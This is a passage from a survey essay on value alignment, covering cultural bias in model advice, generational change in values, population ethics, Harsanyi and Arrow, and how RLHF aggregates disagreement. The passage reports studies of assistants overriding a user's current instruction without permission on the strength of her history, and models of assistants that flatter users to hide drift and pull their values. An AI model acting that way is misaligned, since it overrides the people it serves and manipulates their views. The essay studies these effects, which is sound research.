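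Developers also write rules of conduct, such as the principles that OpenAI used in training GPT-6 Astra. They have to decide, for example, whether an assistant should defer to an adult's wishes when her family objects. People outside these companies may be losing influence, because developers are replacing some human raters with synthetic data and AI judges. Ahmed and colleagues warn that this could remove ways for people to contest the values in a model.

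### Whose values current models express

Early tests used survey questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which five GPT models gave answers similar to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 models on the same everyday requests they had shown to people, and had another model judge the values in the replies. In English, every model's replies were almost exclusively secular-rational and self-expressive, which covered the positions of only 41% of the people in the study. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

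Advice on personal dilemmas might be more revealing than either test. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to advise users from ten countries on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a manager's mistaken decision. Two AI judges scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than World Values Survey answers from the user's country. The gap for Nigeria was 1.85 points. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers.

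These gaps depend on a doubtful benchmark. Jeripity Venkata uses survey question 75 to measure attitudes to gender and question 71 to measure attitudes to authority. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same wave of the survey but classifies both as questions about trust in institutions. If that classification is right, we can learn little from the size of the gaps or the exception for Japan.

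Comparisons that do not use the benchmark are safer. When users named their country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not differ significantly between languages. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude leans towards individualism partly because Anthropic's written principles stress autonomy, but GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained under its own rules, leaned that way by almost the same amount. A cause common to both companies, such as similar training text, would fit these results better.

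Results from multiple-choice tests can depend on how the questions are presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put survey questions to five leading models of the time and changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the answers. The resulting shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reordering the options may therefore change how close a model appears to be to Sweden or Nigeria. Zhang, Milli and colleagues' finding is more convincing than most because their models wrote replies freely, though it depends on an AI judge that agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time.

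### Whether prompts or local data correct the bias

The easiest remedy is to tell the model where the user is from. Wedgwood and colleagues asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering thirteen countries and seven languages. They measured the distance, from 0 to 1, between a model's answer and the distribution of human answers in the matching country or language group. For the models' ordinary answers in English, the distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each kind of prompt reduced this distance, with negative numbers for prompts that increased it.

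| Model | Local language only | "I am from this country" | "Answer as if you are from this country" | "How would someone from this country answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language alone barely affected the match or made it worse. The best prompt reduced the distance by about a fifth for GPT-5.4, mostly on conspicuous subjects such as religion, and helped little with trust in institutions. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable because one answer can't match a divided population. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, a model that answers yes is still 0.4 away.

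Three of the four models did best when asked to predict what somebody else would say. They seem to know more about other cultures than they use when a user only mentions where she lives. The dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky involves a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour. But the models' knowledge is imperfect. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust institutions, and *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models place different countries close together, near the middle of most scales. Wedgwood and colleagues also tried three smaller models built for particular languages, but none predicted local answers to Arabic, Russian and Hindi questions as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did.

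Training on local answers has a stronger effect, but it can make a model's answers for different countries far too similar. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small open models on World Values Survey responses from up to 14 countries, then had them play people of various nationalities, ages and social classes. Training brought the models' answers closer to those of the corresponding humans by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. But on a measure of how much answers differ between countries, where real people score 37.9, the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and all scored below 11 afterwards. One version of Google's Gemma 2 fell to 0.5, so it gave nearly the same answers whichever country it was representing.

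A rising match can hide this loss because a model scores higher if it never gives the minority's answer. If 60% of a group answers A and 40% answers B, a model that always says A matches a randomly chosen member 60% of the time, while a model that says A and B in the right proportions matches only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The six models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the effect may be weaker in larger models, but scoring a large model this way creates the same incentive to leave out the minority's answer.

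Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried to improve the data instead. They asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%. Standard training methods could then learn preferences in all four directions, which had been difficult even with an older dataset of answers from 21 models. They used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. The method is promising, but this first dataset is incomplete because none of the five countries is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

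### Adapting to each culture or holding common standards

Even if training could make a model match every country's opinions, it isn't obvious that developers should want this. Johnson and colleagues distinguish three positions. Monists believe in one correct moral ranking. Relativists deny that cultures share any standards. Pluralists hold that several conflicting values can each be legitimate, though some may fit a given situation better than others.

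An AI assistant that gives the same individualist advice to hundreds of millions of people could wear down customs that those people value. A relativist might reasonably ask what authority a Californian company has to advise a family in Lagos on how to arrange a marriage. But people within a country also disagree, which is a problem for relativism. Suppose 70% of adults in a country think that a married woman should give up her career. An assistant that adopts the majority view sides against the other 30%, even when one of them asks it for help. And if being morally right just means being accepted by the local majority, a reformer is wrong by definition until most people agree with her.

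People who ask for advice are not a random sample of their country either. A woman who asks how to refuse an arranged marriage is more likely than her neighbours to object to the custom, so the national average is a poor guide to what she wants, and advice that departs from it isn't necessarily biased. This is another problem for audits like Jeripity Venkata's that score advice by its distance from local opinion.

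Common standards can protect dissenters, but they may reflect the values of the people who write them. Johnson and colleagues point out that critics have accused even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of favouring Western liberal values. A standard is not wrong elsewhere just because it began in one place, but its origin is a reason to ask who took part in drafting it. A worldwide majority does not settle what the standard should be either. The German commission would have forbidden cars to choose between people by age, although the preference for saving the young was among the strongest on the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues accept that the public need not be the main judge of such rules, but warn of a backlash when a car first sacrifices a child.

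The two sides are closer on some kinds of adaptation than on others. If an assistant changes its tone for a user in another country, or does not assume she will decide alone, it does little harm to a dissenter, because she can correct it. But failing to mention that the law allows her to refuse a marriage could harm her greatly. Designers could therefore apply some standards everywhere, such as giving accurate information about people's options and refusing to help anyone coerce them, and adapt the rest to what each user says about herself. Falk and colleagues found that nationality accounts for at most 13.5% of the variation in any preference they measured, which favours adapting to the person over adapting to the country.

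This compromise is still not neutral. A family that sees the marriage as its own decision will object to a machine that privately tells a daughter how to refuse it, and she may agree with her family. The designer has put the daughter's freedom to choose above the custom, and needs a moral argument to justify that, because survey results can't justify it.

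## Preferences across generations

The daughter and her parents share a culture but belong to different generations. She may want to choose her own husband because she is young, because people of every age have recently changed their minds about marriage, or because she grew up at a different time from her parents. Social scientists call these age, period and cohort effects. A system that plans decades ahead would need to know which effect explains her preference, since each would lead to different preferences in the future.

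### Why one survey cannot separate age from generation

An age effect comes with growing older, whatever year a person was born. A period effect comes from what is happening in the year of the survey and can affect all ages at once, as a financial crash might. A cohort effect comes from when people were born and brought up, and stays with them.

Suppose a survey in 2026 finds that 70-year-olds value obedience more than 30-year-olds do. The older group was born around 1956 and the younger around 1996, so the survey cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of when people grew up. If the gap is an age effect, today's 30-year-olds will come to value obedience more as they get older, and the country's views on obedience may be much the same in 2066. If it is a cohort effect, they will keep their present views, and the older view will disappear as the people who hold it die.

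Repeating the survey for decades does not fully solve the problem, because a person's age equals the current year minus her year of birth. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, imagines a score that rises by one point for each year of age, one for each calendar year and one for each later year of birth. Since age and birth year add up to the calendar year, the same scores would result from a period effect of two points a year alone, or from age and cohort effects of two points each with no period effect. The data can rule out many other combinations and reveal sudden departures from a trend, such as the lasting effect of a war on children. But to separate the steady trends, a researcher has to assume something about at least one of them, and Bell argues that methods presented as needing no such assumption contain a hidden one.

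The best-known claim about generations and values is Inglehart's, that people form their priorities in youth, according to how secure life is then, and largely keep them. He used it to explain surveys from 1970 in six West European societies, which compared *materialists*, who put economic and physical security first, with *post-materialists*, who put autonomy and self-expression first. Materialists were 12 times as numerous as post-materialists among people aged 65 or over, but slightly outnumbered among those born after the Second World War. Inglehart therefore predicted that Western countries would become more post-materialist as older people died.

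The 1970 figures did not rule out that the young would become materialist as they aged. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, Inglehart addresses this possibility with 35 years of further trends, a cohort analysis, and comparisons between rich and poor countries. He concludes that the predicted change has happened.

Inglehart's critics mostly dispute the cause of the trend towards post-materialism. He had treated period effects as small and temporary, but later analyses of a longer run of surveys found that existing cohorts had become more post-materialist as Europe grew richer. Critics also objected that his questionnaire lists "fighting rising prices" as one of the goals, so the answers may depend on current inflation. His defenders found that the trend persisted in eight countries after they adjusted for inflation and unemployment. That addresses the objection about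 prices, but it does not show that values are fixed in youth.

### A large change in American opinion

The General Social Survey has asked Americans about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex since 1973. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, analysed 39,772 answers. The share of people who called these relations "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018.

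They estimated how acceptance varied with survey year and year of birth, then used the two slopes to split the rise into change within cohorts and replacement of older cohorts by newer ones. The figures below are in percentage points. The two parts do not add up exactly to the total because they come from straight lines fitted to the data.

| Period | Total change | Change within cohorts | Replacement of cohorts |
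|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | about 17 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | about 27 | 21.0 | 8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | about 47 | 27.2 | 17.4 |

Before 1991, opinion seemed to change little. New cohorts were more accepting than the ones they replaced, but existing cohorts were becoming less so. A 1991 forecast based on cohort replacement would have put the rise in acceptance by 2018 at about 7 points. The actual rise was more than 40 points, because people of all ages became more accepting.

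Bell's problem also applies to this division, because the replacement column combines cohort and age effects and the other column combines period and age effects. The total change is much more certain than its explanation. *The Liberalization of American Attitudes to Homosexuality* attributes earlier researchers' conflicting conclusions about the same attitudes to assumptions they had not stated. Kranjac and Wagmiller also found that the replacement effect shrank by 46% when they adjusted for changes in the population's education, religious attendance and other characteristics.

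Opinion can also reverse. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in May 2026. The margin of error was 4 points, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Most of the fall came from Republicans, whose support had peaked at 55% in 2021 and 2022, according to Gallup, and was down to 37%. Generations do not replace each other in four years, so people must have changed either their minds or their party. In an earlier report, Gallup expected support to resume its growth in the coming decades if young adults and the generations after them stay supportive, but nobody can yet check whether they will.

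### People nobody can ask

Suppose the cyclist's city uses a planning system to decide whether to keep the canal or fill it in and build a road. The decision will affect people for a century or more. The system can survey today's residents but not those of 2126, and a forecast of their preferences could be as wrong as the forecast from 1991.

The decision will also affect who those residents are. Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* that if your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A road changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, perhaps nobody in the city would have existed if the city had kept the canal. Suppose these people have noisier lives and worse lungs than the people who would have lived beside the canal, but their lives are still well worth living. The road has not made any of them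 worse off, since without it they would never have been born. If an act can be wrong only when it makes somebody worse off, the city has not wronged them. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

Parfit replied that we should compare outcomes rather than the fates of particular people. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. When the numbers differ, theorems about adding up welfare complicate the comparison. Other philosophers hold that an act can wrong a person by creating her in a bad enough condition, even if she is glad to exist, but it is hard to say why she should complain about the only life she could have had. A few, including David Boonin, accept that such choices wrong nobody and are not wrong.

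The non-identity problem is especially awkward for a system whose objective is to satisfy preferences. If a living person has stopped wanting something because she lost it, an assistant can ask what she wanted before or offer it again. The residents of 2126 may not miss a canal they have never seen, and they have no earlier preferences to consult. A planner could therefore satisfy future preferences easily by arranging for people who want little. None of them could say that she would otherwise have been better off, since she would not have existed. Parfit's comparison counts against this plan only if quality of life means something more than getting what one wants.

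Designers must also decide how much later people's interests count. Few people dispute that economists should discount future goods, partly because money invested today will buy more later and an extra pound will matter less to people who are richer. People do disagree about whether to discount well-being itself because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, a harm 100 years away counts for 37% of the same harm today, and a harm 500 years away for less than 1%. At 5%, one death today outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years. The economist Frank Ramsey called the practice ethically indefensible in 1928, and Parfit thought distance in time was no better a reason to care less about people than distance in space.

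Those who favour a positive discount rate reply that present people do discount the future when they save and invest, so a government that refuses to do so overrides the preferences it is supposed to serve. In the climate policy debate of the 2000s, William Nordhaus used a rate of 1.5% a year, guided by market behaviour, and Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive. A harm a century away keeps 23% of its weight at Nordhaus's rate and 90% at Stern's. The argument from markets is weak here because future people do not trade in them.

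A better argument for discounting is that without it, a long and populous future could require the present generation to give up nearly everything. But a limit on what any generation owes would address that worry directly, without making distant people count for almost nothing. Developers who train a system to maximise discounted reward, as is common in reinforcement learning, also choose a discount rate, usually for technical reasons.

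### Assistants that remember old values

Present systems might also shape what later people want. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, model a population in which everybody has a personal assistant. They represent a user's values as a point in space. A second point is the assistant's record of her values, and a third, which they call the environment, is the set of values that would serve her best under current conditions. The environment moves as technology and society change. At each step, three things happen:

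- She learns from experience, which closes a fraction *w* of the gap between her values and the environment.
- The assistant influences her, which closes a fraction *a* of the gap between her values and its record.
- The assistant updates its record, closing a fraction *l* of the gap between the record and her current values.

Suppose the environment moves in a straight line at speed *v*, and there are no random changes or other people. Eventually all three points move at the same speed. The record can move at speed *v* only if it trails her values by *v/l*, so at each step the assistant pulls her back by *a* × *v/l*. Her learning has to overcome that pull and still carry her forward by *v*. Since learning moves her by *w* times her distance from the environment, that distance must be

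$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{a}{l}\right).$$

This matches Tomašev and colleagues' own analysis. The table takes *v* = 0.01, *w* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.2.

| Assistant | Record trails user by | User trails environment by | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.1 | 10 |
| Updates quickly (*l* = 0.2) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Updates slowly (*l* = 0.02) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 110 |

If each step were a month, the user would be more than nine years behind with the slow assistant and ten months behind with no assistant. Tomašev and colleagues prove that in this model the combined error of user and assistant always grows with *a*, so no fixed strength of influence above zero is best.

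The user may not notice that she and the assistant are both falling behind, because the gap between her values and the assistant's record does not depend on how strongly the assistant pulls her. The assistant can still seem to understand her well. Flattery can hide even a large gap. By the paper's formula for how often people use an assistant, a gap of 0.5 would reduce use to 29%, but an assistant flattering enough to hide 90% of the penalty would keep it at 88%. The basic model leaves out one natural protection, because it assumes that using the assistant less does not weaken its pull. An assistant does more damage if it also supplies people's information. If half of what the user learns about the world reflects the assistant's record, her lag with the quick assistant rises from 0.2 to 0.45.

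The simulations add influence from other people and random changes in users' values. By default they follow 1,000 users for 10,000 steps, with values in 60 dimensions. Stronger influence from assistants lowered users' utility when the environment drifted, and slowed their recovery when it jumped. In one run, a large jump left users with strong assistants (*a* = 0.5) far from the new environment for the remaining 120 steps, while those with weak ones (*a* = 0.1) recovered quickly. Tomašev and colleagues describe the first group as trapped, but also prove that the system always settles, so all users eventually adapt after a single jump. With the paper's default settings (*w* = 0.05, *l* = 0.1), the update rules imply that an average user covers half the distance to the new environment in about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 with a weak one and 80 with a strong one.

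Institutions also respond to what people value, and adding this to the model slows the environment itself. If users have the slow assistant from the table and the environment also closes 5% of the gap between itself and people's average values at each step, society changes at a speed of 0.0015, compared with 0.0067 without assistants. The users' lag falls from 1.1 to 0.17 because the environment has slowed down with them, so someone who measured only how well people fitted their society would see little wrong.

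All these results assume that each group has a best set of values at each moment, and that a person's utility falls as they move away from it. By that measure, someone who opposed slavery in a society built on it was badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues disclaim any moral conclusion and list this assumption about values among the model's limits, along with the assumption that everyone uses an assistant. The model also has no births or deaths, so it omits the replacement of cohorts, which accounted for 17 points of the change in American opinion. Tomašev and colleagues say the model applies within a generation.

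There is some evidence for parts of the mechanism. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes assistants that override a user's current instruction, without her permission, because of what they have learned about her over time. It collects public reports of this from everyday use, then reproduces the conflict in controlled tests of six models. This evidence covers what assistants do for people, but not yet how people's values change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks for a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them and then learn the reinforced beliefs. It reports lasting falls in the diversity of real conversations after new versions of GPT appeared. Such a loop could explain the falls, but so could new models attracting different users or tasks.

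### Lock-in and moral decline

Value lock-in occurs when the values of one period become hard for later people to revise. If Europeans had built persuasive assistants in 1750 and fixed their values then, the assistants might have defended the slave trade for the next century. Written principles that developers never revise could have a similar effect. In the model, a fixed set of developers' values permanently keeps users from the values that would serve them best, instead of only delaying them. If the pull towards the developers' values is as strong as the effect of users' own learning, users settle halfway between the two sets of values.

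A system that followed every change would be dangerous too. An assistant that kept pace with its users in Germany in the 1930s would have learned to help them persecute their neighbours. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to older values could protect people against changes such as the erosion of human rights. Their equations are the same whether the environment is moving towards justice or cruelty, and if it is moving towards cruelty, the user who lags by 1.1 is better protected than the one who lags by 0.1. With the default settings, a moral panic lasting 20 steps would move users 64% of the way towards its values without an assistant, but only about 20% with a strong one. The same assistant would also delay their acceptance of a lasting improvement.

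Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's influence and speeding up its updates whenever users' values are far from those best suited to their environment. But a designer can't measure that distance without knowing which values are best. If a panic were misclassified as progress, the rule would remove the assistant's protection just when people needed it.

A system might be able to learn from history how moral views improve. *ProgressGym* (2024) offers a way to test this, using nine centuries of text and 18 language models trained to represent different periods. The tasks include keeping up with changing values, predicting the next change, and managing the feedback between people's values and an AI system's. It also provides two kinds of baseline method, one that keeps learning as values change and one that projects past changes forward.

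Projecting past trends in values can give wrong predictions. Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.7 points a year between 1996 and 2022, so a straight line would have predicted 78% for 2026, when the actual figure was 65%. Trends over centuries may be steadier, but surviving texts mostly record the views of people who could write. More fundamentally, a system rewarded for predicting the next period's values gets the same reward for predicting decline as for predicting progress. Americans disagree about whether the rise in support was progress and the later fall a decline, or the reverse, and data on past opinions cannot settle that disagreement. Someone has to label some changes as improvements, and the labels will reflect that person's own morality.

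Both worries are reasons to keep the means of correcting mistakes, such as accurate information, open argument and the power to alter or replace the system. People who keep these can abandon bad values, whether they inherited them or adopted them themselves. However, a later generation might vote to give these means up, and a system that prevented this would be locking in one of our values.

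## Adding up many people's preferences

A vote to give up those means would also bind the people who voted against it. The utilitarian rule for settling such disagreements is to add up how much each option is worth to each person and pick the option with the highest total.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived this rule, apart from the weights, from three premises about a planner who decides on everyone's behalf:

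- Each person's preferences among lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The planner's preferences meet them too.
- If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. If some people prefer one and nobody prefers the other, the planner prefers it as well.

The planner must then rank options by a weighted sum, $W = \sum_i w_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is person *i*'s utility and $w_i$ is a positive weight.

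An example with two people shows why the rule has to be a sum. Ann and Ben can receive 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 each. The planner treats them alike, so she scores the two unequal outcomes equally. If she tosses a coin to choose between those two, Ann and Ben each expect 5. Both are therefore indifferent between the toss and a certain 5, so the planner must be indifferent too. She values the toss at the average of the two unequal outcomes' scores, which is the same as the score of either one. Each unequal outcome must then score the same as the equal one, so only the total matters.

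An egalitarian will reply that the toss is worse because it is sure to leave somebody with nothing, which amounts to rejecting the third premise for lotteries. The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. If Ann and Ben both need the only available kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ann, yet a planner who maximises expected utility must be indifferent between the two. A utilitarian can answer that if people care about a fair chance, their utilities should reflect that.

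The theorem does not determine how much weight each person's preferences should get. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because an impartial person would choose as if she had the same chance of being anyone. Sen doubted that the resulting sum was utilitarian, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent people's preferences among gambles and need not measure how well their lives go.

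### Five objections to the sum

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists interpersonal comparison, evil preferences and the desire for status among the open problems for a machine that serves more than one person. Philosophers have argued about all three for decades.

When an app sends nine cyclists down the back streets, each cyclist gains 1 point and one resident loses 12 because she can't sleep. With equal weights, the total falls by 3. But her scale has no natural unit, so we could just as well halve all her scores. Her loss would then be 6 and the total would rise by 3.

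Utilitarians reply that people make such comparisons every day. A parent can tell that one child's broken arm matters more than another's missed football match. Harsanyi thought we do this by imagining ourselves with somebody else's tastes and circumstances, assuming that human minds work in similar ways. This allows only rough comparisons, but they may be enough to tell whether the resident's loss is below 9, as it must be for the cyclists to win. A machine could more simply score everyone's best option 1 and worst option 0, but in choosing which hospital to close, it would then count someone who hardly cares as much as someone who would lose her dialysis ward.

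In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a creature that always gains more from a resource than other people lose by giving it up. Maximising the sum of utilities would mean giving it everything. Utilitarians point out that no human being is like this, because people enjoy each further meal or room less than the last, so spreading things around usually produces a larger sum. Parfit added that nobody can really imagine the monster's life, which makes our reaction to it weak evidence. Both replies seem fair to me as far as they concern people, but a person can imitate the monster by exaggerating how much they would gain, and any rule that counts reported intensity rewards those who report the most.

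Some people want others to suffer. If 10,000 spectators each gain 1 point from watching a bully humiliate a man who loses 1,000, the humiliation raises the total. In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, so he would not count the spectators' enjoyment. He thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards people, and that goodwill towards a spectator is no reason to help him hurt someone else. This exclusion gives the right answer, but the theorem's third premise must then concern edited preferences instead of people's actual ones. Whoever edits them also needs a moral view to decide what to exclude, since a man who wants a fraudster to suffer may call it justice.

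The desire for status has the same mathematical form as malice. In a simplified version of a model from Russell's *Human Compatible*, Ann's utility is her own well-being plus *s* times her lead over Ben:

$$U_A = w_A + s(w_A - w_B) = (1+s)\,w_A - s\,w_B.$$

(Here *w* stands for well-being, not weight.) The minus sign means that Ann gains when Ben's life gets worse. If Harsanyi's exclusion covers this preference, it removes part of what people want from houses, degrees and job titles. A utilitarian can reply that if Ben cares about status equally, adding the two utilities gives $w_A + w_B$, because the status terms cancel. A machine serving both would then ignore their contest for status, although one serving only Ann would help her outdo Ben. But if Ann has *s* = 0.5 and Ben has *s* = 0, the total is $1.5\,w_A + 0.5\,w_B$. The planner then gives Ann's well-being three times the weight of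 Ben's because only she cares about status.

The last objection is that adding up preferences ignores the separateness of persons. A patient who puts up with the dentist's drill gets the benefit herself. John Rawls argued in 1971 that utilitarians treat society like one such patient, even though the people who suffer are often not those who benefit. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician at a television station is trapped and suffering painful shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. If enough people are watching, maximising the sum of preferences would mean leaving him there until the match ends.

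Utilitarians answer that societies already make such trades. They build stadiums and broadcast matches for the pleasure of millions, knowing that a few construction workers and travelling fans will die. And anyone who refuses to add across people at all will struggle to explain why a rescuer should save five people instead of one. This is a good argument for some addition, but it does not show that enough small pleasures can outweigh any agony. A planner could still refuse to let any number of trivial gains outweigh a serious harm, though she would then have to say which gains count as trivial.

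### Arrow's theorem and what intensity adds

A planner who distrusts these comparisons might use only people's rankings. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options and a finite number of voters, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive social ranking, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, society does too.
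- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Three residents disagree about whether to keep a canal, drain it for a park or build a road there.

| | Canal | Park | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second resident | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Third resident | 8 | 0 | 10 |
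| Sum | 18 | 19 | 12 |

Two of the three residents prefer the canal to the park, two prefer the park to the road, and two prefer the road to the canal. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although each resident's own preferences are consistent.

The sum does not, because it uses the scores as well as the order. It ranks the park first and compares the park with the canal using only the scores for those two, so adding or removing the road makes no difference. Sen showed in 1970 that measuring intensity escapes Arrow's result only if we can also compare one person's units with another's. If we were free to multiply the first resident's scores by ten, the canal would win by 108 to 100.

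Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems because it depends on people's preferences being incomparable and on the need to give voters a reason to be honest. The first point is right if machines can compare people's preferences. The second concerns a different theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s, and a machine that asks people how much they care still has to give them a reason to answer honestly.

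### Populations of different sizes

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed set of people. Decisions such as whether to fill in a canal also affect how many people will live, and here philosophers have proved further impossibility results. Eckersley sets out one by Gustaf Arrhenius that uses four conditions, all of them attractive:

- *Quality*: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
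- *Dominance addition*: improving everyone's life and adding more lives worth living does not make things worse.
- *Inequality aversion*: if a well-off group lives alongside a large enough badly-off one, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, even at a level only a little above that of the badly-off.
- *Egalitarian dominance*: of two equal populations of the same size, the one with higher welfare is better.

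The following populations, with invented numbers, show the conflict.

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| P: 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Q: 1,000 people at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | 200,000 | 2 |
| R: 100,000 people at 2 | 200,000 | 2 |
| S: 100,000 people at 3 | 300,000 | 3 |

Dominance addition makes Q at least as good as P. Inequality aversion makes R at least as good as Q, and egalitarian dominance makes S better than R, so S is better than P. But if a life at 3 counts as barely worth living, the quality condition makes P at least as good as S, so no ranking can satisfy all four conditions. A planner who maximises the total violates the quality condition by preferring S to P, a result Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. One who maximises the average violates dominance addition, because the extra lives in Q lower the average.

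Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective function that ranks every outcome. He offers two replacements. The first is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked. It must leave at least two of the comparisons in the cycle undecided, because if only one were undecided, the other three would settle it by transitivity. The second is a set of probabilities about which outcome is better. Whichever ranking is correct, it breaks at least one of the four conditions. The chances of breaking each one therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of *n* steps, at least one condition has a chance of 1/*n* or more of being broken.

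The theorems are sound, but they don't establish the conclusion on their own. They show that every complete ranking has an unwelcome implication, and a person can decide to accept one. In 2021 more than two dozen philosophers and economists jointly argued that an adequate theory of population need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build an axiom into a machine while there is so little agreement about it. That is a reasonable political argument, and it doesn't depend on the impossibility theorems.

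A system with an uncertain objective must still act. Eckersley suggests that it could wait, ask for supervision, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but admits that none of these is ideal. Waiting, for example, also affects who will live. If the system instead averages over its uncertainty, it has a single objective again, as the robot in the off-switch game would if it could learn nothing by waiting. Eckersley's proposal therefore makes most sense where a person is available to answer. He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would rarely disempower others.

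These results also apply only to decisions that affect how many people are born. A medical system that decides who gets treatment may do this, as Eckersley points out, but a chatbot choosing between two answers to a tax question normally does not.

### What RLHF does with disagreement

Developers who train a chatbot by RLHF combine many people's preferences, but not in the way Harsanyi described. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A by 3 units and 40% prefer answer B by 10 units. If we score each person's less preferred answer at zero, A is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average and B is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4.0, so a utilitarian would choose B.

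Suppose each person compares the two answers once and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Someone who prefers A by 3 units picks it 95.3% of the time. Someone who prefers B by 10 almost never picks A. The pooled share for A is 0.6 × 95.3%, or 57%, against 43% for B. The reward model therefore scores A about 0.29 higher than B, and training makes the chatbot more likely to answer with A.

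Once people are nearly certain to choose an option, preferring it more strongly barely changes its share of choices. If the minority preferred B by only 3 units, B's share would be 41%. Raising the preference to 10 units adds two percentage points, and raising it to 1,000 adds almost nothing more. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) proves a similar result for a 70% majority with a mild preference. However strongly the other 30% object, the fitted reward still favours the majority's option, so the loss to the population has no limit.

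Intensity does have some effect, because people make more mistakes when their preferences are weak. If the majority preferred A by less than about 1.6 units, they would choose B often enough for it to win. But the same 57% would appear if every user preferred A by 0.29 units, in which case A would be the better answer. No statistical method can distinguish the two populations using one anonymous comparison per person.

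With more than two answers, Bradley–Terry reward learning resembles a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. His rule ranks candidates by points, which is equivalent to ranking them by how often each one beats a randomly chosen rival. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that reward learning ranks answers in exactly this order if it has unlimited data and can give each answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the answer's score, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

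The Borda rule favours answers that many people find acceptable. Suppose 55% of raters rank a frank answer first, a tactful one second and an evasive one third, while 45% rank them tactful, evasive, frank. The frank answer beats each of the others 55% of the time. The tactful answer beats the frank one 45% of the time and the evasive one every time, so it wins with an average of 72.5% against the frank answer's 55%. This may be a sensible compromise, but it breaks Arrow's third condition, because if developers drop the evasive answer, which nobody ranked first, the frank one wins by 55% to 45%.

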